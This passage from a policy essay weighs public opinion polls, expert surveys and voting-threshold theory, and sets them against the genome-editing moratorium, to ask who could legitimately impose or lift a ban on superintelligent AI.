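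At the end of September, the firm that ran the 2025 survey asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence by name, defining it as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of the 58% may not have wanted a law against building it, just as many people disapprove of gambling but would not outlaw it. Some might also have accepted a government building it.

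AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey on 10 and 11 June 2026 that asked the same 1,007 likely voters to compare a ban with different alternatives. The ban would make it "illegal for the time being" to build AI more powerful than any in existence, according to AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). Companies could build more powerful systems only after further research had proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

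The table sorts the main results by what respondents were supporting.

| What the answer expresses | Source and date of poll | Choice put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Support for regulation | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% support |
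| Support for stopping | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |
| Support for a conditional prohibition | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% for the ban |
| Support for a conditional prohibition | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% for the ban |
| Opposition to building | Mousicos, September 2026 | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
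| Support for a permanent or conditional prohibition | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI, or only once it is safe | 64% |
| Support for a permanent prohibition | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Support for a pause and a permanent ban together | Common Dreams, September 2026 | The Sanders–Casar proposal | 68% |

Pollsters use "pause" loosely. In the 2025 survey, just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate "pause" until safety was proven, which is a conditional prohibition.

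### What "never" means to a respondent

Two of these polls addressed permanence. The Data for Progress question described a permanent ban, and the 2025 survey let people say that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Neither asked whether a ban should continue after researchers had found a safe method, or whether later generations should be free to repeal it. Someone counted in the 30% might never want superintelligence built but still think that later generations should decide for themselves, so that answer is poor evidence of support for binding them.

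A pollster could fairly easily find out whether people who support a ban on superintelligence want it to be permanent. The pollster could ask half the sample about a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe, and the other half about a ban with no end. The next questions would ask supporters of either ban whether they would keep it if most scientists came to think superintelligence was safe, and how large a majority should be able to lift it in 50 years. If support fell sharply at this second stage, the sponsors of a permanent ban would know that they had been relying on people who did not want a permanent one.

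### Polls outside the United States

Polls on superintelligence itself are much rarer in other countries. In January 2025, YouGov polled just over 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those polled, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The British result is close to the American ones, but the two countries together have about 5% of the world's people.

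Attitudes to AI in general vary widely between regions. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos questions people online and warns that its samples in countries such as China and India are more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

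People who like AI products might still want to ban superintelligence, but regional differences this large make it risky to assume that the world agrees with Americans. Europe, the United States and Canada have about 14% of the world's people. If 60% of them favoured a ban and 45% of everyone else did, worldwide support would be only 47%.

### Opinions formed on the spot

People often answer questions about things they have never considered. In 1964, the American political scientist Philip Converse published a study of people who had answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides between interviews, seemingly at random, on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Converse concluded that they had no real opinion and had supplied one because an interviewer asked. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and his colleagues asked people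 in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion on it.

Superintelligence doesn't exist, and few people have had reason to form a settled view of it. In the 2025 survey, just under half of respondents correctly assessed whether today's AI can deceive humans. Steady results from one poll to the next don't show that opinions are settled, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. To detect switching, a pollster would have to use the method of Converse's interviewers and question the same people about a ban several times.

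The swing from 63% to 21% in the AI Policy Institute's survey is consistent with voters ranking standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, so it isn't proof that people answered at random. The institute reads the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. The swing does show that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered, so a single figure is misleading unless the alternative is given with it.

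Some evidence also suggests that opposition to superhuman AI doesn't come mainly from ignorance. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed, or should be developed only once it was safe, compared with 49% of those with low scores. High scorers were also more likely to be older and to have been to college, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. But the result makes it less likely that the majority would disappear if everyone knew more.

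### Agreement, wording and sponsors

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In experiments in the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. When they put the opposite statement to a similar group, 57% agreed.

Several AI polls show signs of the same bias. In the 2025 survey, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, but more of them supported heavily regulated development than any other approach, so at least a few must have supported both. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down and 76% agreed that people needed to keep up with it. At least 42% must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible but suggest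 quite different policies.

The AI Policy Institute's highest figures also come from statements that respondents could only agree or disagree with. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Respondents had just considered a statement that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. Anyone who accepted that statement would have found it awkward to reject the next one. Only 21% of the same sample preferred a ban on more powerful AI to mandatory standards, although some people probably thought the standards would keep AI under control.

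Descriptions can also favour one side. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, such as developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Only 63% said yes, which is surprising given those examples. The next question asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before release, and mentioned no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute says its central questions put the counterargument alongside regulation, but its three options (a ban, standards or no regulation) mention neither slower innovation nor competition with China. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards was fairer because it mentioned a drawback, and 86% still said yes.

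Most of the polls that ask directly about a ban come from organizations that want one, or at least much stricter rules. The figures may still be accurate, but the sponsors choose which questions to ask and which results to publicize. For example, AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred regulatory guardrails to no regulation, an alternative that only 6% chose. A sponsor's result is more credible when pollsters with no stake in the matter find the same thing. They have done so for regulation, but they have not found majority support for a permanent ban.

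### Why an answer isn't a vote

Someone who tells a pollster that she supports a permanent ban on superintelligence is expressing an opinion, not authorizing anyone to act. No law or rule gives a majority in a poll any legal effect, and the result binds neither supporters nor opponents. Congress would be unresponsive if it ignored the 68%, but it would not break a promise or overturn a decision. If the ban proved disastrous, voters could remove members of Congress but not the poll's respondents.

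This last point is weaker than it seems, because nobody can remove the voters in a referendum either. A more important difference is that referendum voters know beforehand that they are making a decision they will have to live with. They can listen to both campaigns and argue with their neighbours first. A survey respondent has a few seconds to answer, and can support a ban in one question and reject it in the next without having to choose.

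The political scientist Sidney Verba made the best case for treating polls as a democratic institution in a lecture published in 1996. He argued that surveys represent citizens more equally than most political activity does, because a random sample doesn't depend on who has the money, time or confidence to take part. This is a strong reason to prefer polls to petitions, whose signatories choose themselves. But an equal chance of being asked doesn't give people equal power, because a survey of 2,000 people reaches about one American adult in 130,000, and the rest can't answer the question or object to its wording.

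Respondents also disagree about who should have the authority to decide. In the 2025 survey, the most popular choices to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI. Even if poll answers could authorize a decision, a legislator who cited the 64% to support her own bill would be claiming authority that many of those people wanted to give to scientists.

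### Polls as evidence of how people would vote

Supporters of a ban can accept all this and still argue that consistent majorities are good evidence of what a fair vote would decide. If ten polls by rival firms show the same thing, people can reasonably claim to know what the public wants before it votes.

The reply is convincing for slower development and stricter regulation. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report figures of 64% and 8% from the poll behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published that October. Surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% in February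 and March, and 68% in June and July, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% minimal regulation. Some results are lower. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast.

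Most Americans also still support regulating AI after hearing arguments against it. In a University of Maryland survey, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties went on to favour all five AI regulation proposals it tested, according to CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A referendum on mandatory safety standards would therefore probably pass in the United States.

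The evidence of majority support for a permanent ban is much weaker, and even a large early lead might not last. In September 2012, a poll found that Californians supported Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food, by 61% to 25%. Food and seed companies then helped raise about $45 million to oppose it, roughly five times what its supporters had. It lost in November with 48.6% of the vote. The Sanders–Casar proposal had a similar lead in September 2026, before most voters had heard anyone argue against it, and AI companies could afford a much larger campaign.

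Those companies could also make a persuasive argument about AI's benefits. In the 2025 survey, 58% of adults thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 67% said the same of solving major scientific problems. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research. Supporters of a ban could answer that 66% of adults in the 2025 survey thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Nobody knows which argument would persuade more people in a campaign.

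Polls are a good reason to hold that campaign and the vote at the end of it. They also make it hard for developers to claim that the public wants them to continue as they are. A legislature could even require a referendum on a temporary halt whenever several independent surveys showed majority support for ending the halt. The surveys would help determine when to hold the referendum, but voters would still make the decision.

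## Expert consensus

Many Americans told pollsters in 2025 that scientific organizations should help decide whether anyone develops superhuman AI. A few thousand researchers understand AI far better than everyone else does, so this would be reasonable if the decision were purely technical. But understanding a danger doesn't by itself entitle anyone to decide for the people who face it, and AI researchers disagree about banning superintelligence.

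### The case for letting the knowledgeable decide

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He compares voters to a jury. If jurors convicted a man of murder without listening to the evidence, he could reasonably deny that their verdict had any authority over him. Brennan thinks many voters are no better informed than those jurors, because they have little reason to study the issues when one vote hardly ever changes a result. Everyone else still has to obey the government these voters choose, which Brennan considers a violation of their rights.

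He suggests several alternatives, such as requiring voters to pass a test or letting a council of knowledgeable people veto laws. A government could also let everyone vote, test their political knowledge at the same time, and use the results to estimate what the public would have chosen if it knew more. In the 2025 American poll, people who knew more about AI were more likely to oppose unrestricted work on superhuman AI, so this method might produce a larger majority for a conditional prohibition than an ordinary vote would.

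David Estlund distinguishes between the expert and the boss in *Democratic Authority* (2008). A doctor may know that her patient should stop smoking, but she can't order him to. Estlund holds that authority needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even if they agreed, the experts might share a bias whose harm outweighed the benefit of their knowledge. AI researchers, for example, might share a bias in favor of AI, since most of them liked it enough to make a career of it.

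Brennan accepts that knowledge doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, which is easier to defend. But this doesn't help researchers who want to impose a permanent ban. If most voters know too little to authorize one, it may follow that nobody can, but it doesn't follow that researchers can.

Estlund's theory allows for some authority in emergencies. Suppose a plane crashes and a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. Estlund thinks she has authority over him even if he rejects it, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. Scientists who discovered that a project was about to escape human control might similarly have the authority to order a halt. But the flight attendant can't tell the passenger what to do for the rest of his life, and an emergency wouldn't entitle scientists to forbid a technology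 forever.

### What experts can and cannot answer

AI researchers can estimate the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence, test safety methods on existing systems, and judge how quickly inspectors would notice a forbidden project. But their training doesn't help them decide how much risk a cure for cancer is worth. Two researchers might agree that superintelligence had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 50% chance of curing most cancers, yet disagree about whether to build it. No experiment could settle their disagreement, and a cancer patient or a farmer is as entitled to an opinion on it as they are.

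Experts easily slip from estimating a risk to judging whether it is acceptable. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% estimate of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, while almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug. A researcher who gives that estimate and keeps building has also judged the risk acceptable, and she has no special expertise in making that judgment for other people.

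In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changed. MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes catastrophic AI risks as far above standard tolerability thresholds. The experts estimated the risks, but the thresholds depend on how much risk people will accept. A panel of scientists therefore couldn't certify superintelligence as "safe" until someone told it what chance of disaster counted as safe.

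### When a majority of experts is likely to be right

The jury theorem, published by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, gives a mathematical reason to trust large groups on questions that do have a right answer. It applies to judges who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

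Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than one judge alone. With 11 judges, the majority is right 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

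Independence means that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The table shows what happens when 101 judges aren't independent but each is still right 60% of the time on average.

| How the 101 judges reach their verdicts | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Independently | 98% |
| From shared evidence that misleads them one time in five | 80% |
| In five blocs of about 20, each following its employer's view | 68% |
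| All from the same source | 60% |

For the shared evidence, the calculation assumes each judge is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good and 20% when it is misleading. Adding judges would not help, because the majority would still almost always be wrong when the evidence misled them.

AI researchers' opinions are far from independent of one another. The researchers learned from similar textbooks, read the same papers and study systems that a few companies built in similar ways. Many of the best informed work for those companies. None of them has evidence from a superintelligence, so if today's AI is a poor guide to it, they could all be wrong in the same way.

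Professional habits can have the same effect. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes how the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising, left academics wary of speculating about the future. If a thousand academics decline to predict disaster partly because predictions look unprofessional, their silence is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements that there is no danger. MIT's experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants usually see a summary of one another's answers and can revise their own. This lets them correct mistakes but also makes their agreement less independent.

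### What AI researchers believe

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This most recent evidence makes it hard to dismiss worry about frontier AI as a fringe view. But the figure combines respondents who want to slow development with those who want to stop it, and neither group necessarily wants a permanent ban.

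In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were self-selected and include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines. They did not ask for a slowdown or a ban.

Older surveys give more detail on how researchers' views vary, but AI has changed a great deal since they were conducted. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They had written to about 20,000 people, a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey used three versions of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent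 and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean for one version was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

Well-known researchers disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of doom from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Bengio's estimate is 20%. Different definitions of doom explain some of this spread, but not all of it.

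Some researchers objected to the questions in the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate the field's concern. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that respondents who had given little thought to the subject also had a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominated the sample, but it doesn't show that 5% is accurate.

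In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a larger survey that seems to show much less concern. They invited 99,516 researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Misuse, misinformation and jobs were each named more often, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

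The two surveys are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also excludes people who named related worries. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists 4% for alignment and control, 2% for advanced AI and 1% for disempowerment. Including these would bring the total to at most about 10%, since some answers fell into several categories.

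Experts on AI in general may also know little about this danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports answers from 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. Those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because studying the danger makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study it. Either way, a sponsor could change the apparent consensus by choosing which experts to ask.

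### Whether there is a consensus on a ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. Its evidence includes the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The other 62% gave a lower chance, so this result is better evidence of widespread concern than of a consensus. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

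The closest thing to a vote on a conditional ban is an AAAI survey of 475 people, published in a March 2025 report. About 70% opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence until it could be fully controlled. Opinion may have moved since then, as the November 2026 survey suggests, but the two surveys had different respondents and different questions. There is a fairly strong case that researchers want more safety work, and some evidence that most now want a slower pace. There is no consensus for a conditional ban, let alone a permanent one.

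Experts also disagree about how feasible a ban would be. In a survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. Inspectors could watch a handful of companies, but a ban would be much harder to enforce if dozens of states and groups could develop frontier AI.

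### Money and careers

Researchers at AI companies often own shares in them, and a ban on superintelligence could make those shares worth much less. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares. A company employee who calls for slower development is therefore more credible than one who calls the danger exaggerated, although limits on the whole industry could also protect the leading companies from new competitors. Academics have conflicts of interest too, because companies fund some of their research and hire their students.

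Nonprofits that campaign against superintelligence raise money from people who fear it, and some researchers owe their jobs to that fear. Critics have suggested that AI Impacts might shape its survey to please donors who worry about extinction. AI Impacts replies that such surveys are easy to fund, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents so that people without strong opinions will take part. The sums are tiny compared with those at AI companies, but a small organization can depend heavily on a few donors.

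These interests are a reason to check experts' claims rather than ignore them. The limited evidence suggests that employers affect experts' views less than one might expect. Karanam found that researchers in universities and companies were about equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry, and AI Impacts found a median estimate of at least 5% in both groups. However, both surveys took place before 2025, at a time when a slowdown was less likely and employees had less to lose.

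Researchers may also keep working on something they fear because one person leaving would achieve little. The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to walk out together, which would take effect only if enough researchers at the leading labs signed it. It also proposes asking researchers what stops them from acting on their concerns. Their answers would help outsiders tell whether people stay because they think the risk is worth taking or because nobody wants to be the first to resign.

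### "Broad societal consensus" on edited embryos

Scientists have already tried to delay heritable genome editing until it is safe and has public agreement. This technology changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. Like superintelligence, it affects people who can't yet consent, and its effects could be hard to reverse.

In December 2015, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organizing committee said it would be irresponsible to use gene editing to create a baby until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee didn't explain whose consensus it meant, how to measure it or who would announce that it had been reached.

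Later expert bodies weakened the second condition, societal consensus. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials could be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. It wanted continuing public participation but did not require public agreement. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The organizers of a second summit, held in Hong Kong that week, condemned his work but called for a "responsible translational pathway" towards proper trials. Their criteria included medical need and independent oversight, but not societal consensus.

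Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and 16 other scientists and ethicists tried to restore the condition in *Nature* in March 2019. They proposed a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, after which a country could go ahead if it consulted others and found broad societal consensus among its own people. They said this meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and left national authorities to judge whether it had been reached. In 2020 an international commission recommended "extensive societal dialogue" before any country decided. This was a weaker condition, because a government can complete a dialogue even if most people still object.

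The organizers of a third summit, in London in March 2023, said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", because neither the safety standards nor the rules for its use were in place. They said public discussion was important for deciding whether anyone should ever use it, but did not say how to judge when that discussion was complete. In May 2025, three scientific and industry organizations called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, the American company Preventive announced it had raised $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

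As of 2026, more than ten years after the first summit, there is still no agreed way to establish societal consensus. National laws have done more than the summit's statement to keep clinics from using heritable genome editing. A 2020 review of policies in 96 countries found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed it.

### Who would certify that the conditions are met

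The Future of Life Institute's two conditions for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence are broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. They closely resemble the conditions set for genome editing in 2015, and in both cases nobody has the job of certifying that the conditions are met. If the sponsors of a prohibition don't assign that job, scientists who want to proceed could come to accept public consultation in place of public agreement, as happened with genome editing.

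National academies could judge the first condition, but American and Chinese academies might reach different verdicts under pressure from their governments. A better candidate is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. No more than two of its 40 members may share a nationality or affiliation, so no single country or company can dominate it. The panel's task is to summarize evidence without recommending policies, so governments would have to give it a new mandate before it could certify anything.

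The panel would also depend on AI companies for much of its evidence, and its members could all make the same mistake. Governments could reduce this danger by giving several teams separate access to the systems and asking them to report before comparing results. They could also bar people with shares in AI companies or jobs at campaign groups, though this would exclude some of the best-informed researchers. Every team would need the same definition of "safely and controllably", including a maximum chance of disaster that the public had approved.

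Scientists have no special ability to judge public buy-in. Lander and his colleagues could leave societal consensus to national authorities because a country that allowed edited babies would mostly affect its own people. If the US government declared that Americans had accepted superintelligence, people in Kenya would face the same danger without having been asked. Someone other than the developers and their governments would have to judge public buy-in, using a vote or another procedure that included people outside the developers' countries.

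A prohibition would also make the first condition hard to meet. Researchers can't test a superintelligence without building one, whereas they can study edited embryos in a laboratory without starting a pregnancy. A consensus that superintelligence is safe would therefore have to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. If superintelligence behaved differently from those systems, the experts would probably all be wrong.

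## How large a majority, and how long its decision can bind

Lander and his colleagues never gave a figure for the societal consensus they wanted for edited embryos. A vote on superintelligence would need two exact thresholds, one for adopting a ban and one for ending it. The threshold for ending it matters more to people born later, because they will never have a vote on adopting it.

### The case for a simple majority

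In 1952, the American mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, even if it is a tie. It must treat voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. It must treat the options alike, so that if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too. And if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option must win.

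A rule that a ban needs two thirds of the vote breaks the third condition, because it doesn't treat the two options alike. With 60% in favour, the ban fails, and if everyone switched sides, leaving 40% in favour, it would still fail. A rule that requires two thirds for either side, and otherwise declares a tie, meets the third condition but breaks the fourth, because one extra vote would rarely end the tie. May's theorem doesn't prove that these rules are wrong. Someone can reject the third condition if they give a good reason to treat a ban differently from its absence.

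The political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor gave another argument for simple majority in 1969. They considered a person who doesn't know which side she will take in future votes and wants to lose as rarely as possible. Suppose she is one of three voters, each equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal. Under simple majority, she loses only when both of the others disagree with her, which happens 25% of the time. If a proposal needs all three votes, she can block any she opposes, but the others will block three quarters of those she favours, so she loses 37.5% of the time. Taylor proved that no rule does better than simple majority, whatever the size of the group.

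This result assumes that losing is equally bad for both sides. If each supporter of a ban would lose four times as much from its failure as each opponent would from its passage, the total loss would be smallest with a threshold of 20%, because 20 supporters would lose as much as 80 opponents. If opponents had four times as much to lose, the best threshold would be 80%. Supporters could cite the risk of extinction to argue for 20%, and patients waiting for cures could argue for 80%. A government that chose a threshold this way would have to take a side on the question it was putting to voters.

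### Arguments for a higher threshold

Jean-Jacques Rousseau advised in *The Social Contract* (1762) that the more serious a decision is, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and the more urgent it is, the smaller the majority should be. If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right, the decision is both serious and urgent, so his advice could support requiring either near-unanimity or only a small majority.

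The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A higher threshold makes people less likely to suffer from decisions they voted against, but makes decisions slower and harder to reach, because each holdout can demand something in return for a vote. The best threshold is the one with the lowest total of expected harm from losing votes and burden of reaching decisions. Suppose that moving from a simple majority to two thirds cuts the harm from 36 to 20 and raises the burden from 10 to 20. The total falls from 46 to 40, so two thirds is better. If the harm were half as large at each threshold, the total would be 28 for a simple majority and 30 for two thirds, so a simple majority would be better.

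A permanent ban could greatly harm the losing side, which seems to justify a high threshold, but Buchanan and Tullock's calculation mostly counts the harm done by proposals that pass. In *Political Argument* (1965), the British philosopher Brian Barry illustrated what this leaves out with five strangers in a railway carriage that has no sign about smoking. If they must all agree to forbid smoking, one smoker can fill the carriage with smoke, and if they must all agree to allow it, one objector can stop the other four. Unanimity therefore protects people from each other only if doing nothing is harmless, and supporters of a ban deny that it is.

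Another argument for a higher threshold concerns votes with three or more options. Imagine an electorate with these preferences.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Permanent ban | Conditional ban | No ban |
| 35% | Conditional ban | No ban | Permanent ban |
| 25% | No ban | Permanent ban | Conditional ban |

Dean Ball's view resembles the last group's, since he objected more to "until proven safe" than to "never". A permanent ban beats a conditional one by 65 to 35, a conditional ban beats no ban by 75 to 25, and no ban beats a permanent one by 60 to 40. Whichever option is in force, a majority would prefer one of the others, so simple majorities could keep replacing one option with another forever.

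In 1988, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that, under certain conditions, a 64% threshold always leaves at least one option that no other can defeat. They assumed that each voter prefers whichever policy is closest to their ideal, and that voters' ideals are spread fairly smoothly around a centre rather than split into separate camps. If policies differ on n separate issues, the threshold needed is at most 1 − (n/(n+1))^n, which is 50% for one issue, 55.6% for two, and never more than 63.2% for any number of issues.

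A 64% rule would stop the circle in the example, because the 60% who prefer no ban to a permanent one would be too few to remove a permanent ban. This isn't obviously an improvement, because the sponsors could still get a permanent ban in two steps, even though only 40% prefer it to no ban. They could first win a conditional ban with 75% and then make it permanent with 65%, after which nobody could muster 64% to remove it. The theorem's conditions would also not hold if voters were deeply divided over superintelligence. And a single yes-or-no vote can't produce a circle, so the theorem is no reason to require 64% in one.

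Politicians sometimes choose a threshold by bargaining. Before Montenegro voted on leaving its union with Serbia in 2006, the European Union insisted that independence would need 55% of the vote. Independence won 55.5%, about 2,000 votes more than necessary. If it had won 54%, Montenegro would have stayed in a union that most of its voters wanted to leave.

### Which status quo a supermajority protects

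The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects in *Counting the Many* (2014) that supermajority rules favour the status quo. If a change needs two thirds, one opponent's vote counts for as much as two supporters' votes. She points out that these rules protect any minority that likes the status quo, including a powerful one, and not just the vulnerable minorities that defenders of the rules often say they protect. She would rather slow important decisions in other ways, such as delays that give people time to think.

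With superintelligence, it isn't even clear what the status quo is. No one has built superintelligence, but companies are legally free to do so. A ban would take away that freedom to keep superintelligence from being built. Developers could argue that a ban changes the status quo and should therefore need a two-thirds majority. Supporters of a ban could argue that superintelligence itself would be a much bigger change, so permission to build it should need two thirds.

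If support for a ban was between one third and two thirds, the choice between these two rules would decide the outcome. With the 64% support that the 2025 American poll suggested, a conditional ban would fail under the developers' rule and stand under the other. A permanent ban, with 30% support, would fail under both.

Constitutions that require supermajorities normally use them to protect existing law. One reason is that people know how they live under current law and can only guess about the alternative. Here that reason favours the supporters of a ban, because nobody knows what life with superintelligence would be like. This reason weakens as researchers learn more.

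A rule could require a large majority either to ban superintelligence permanently or to allow it permanently, with a temporary halt until one side wins. This would favour neither side at first, but if neither ever won, the halt would become a permanent ban that no majority had chosen. Applying South Africa's rule for emergencies to the halt would prevent this, because later extensions would need more votes than the first.

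### Bloomington's 95% rule

A draft ordinance before the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, would ban superintelligence in the city and let only a vote of more than 95% of registered voters reverse the ban, one of the most extreme repeal rules anyone has proposed for such a ban. Dave Rollo introduced it after the council voted 9–0 on 10 June 2026 for a resolution he had sponsored, City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The resolution called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence until there was a guarantee that it aligned with human values and well-being.

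No ordinary election could produce that result. About 65% of Indiana's registered voters took part in the 2020 presidential election. At that turnout, the ban would have stayed in force even if everyone who voted had wanted to end it. Scotland had a milder version of this in 1979, when 51.6% of voters supported creating a Scottish assembly. The law required support from 40% of the whole electorate, but many people did not vote, so the Yes vote came to only 33% of the electorate.

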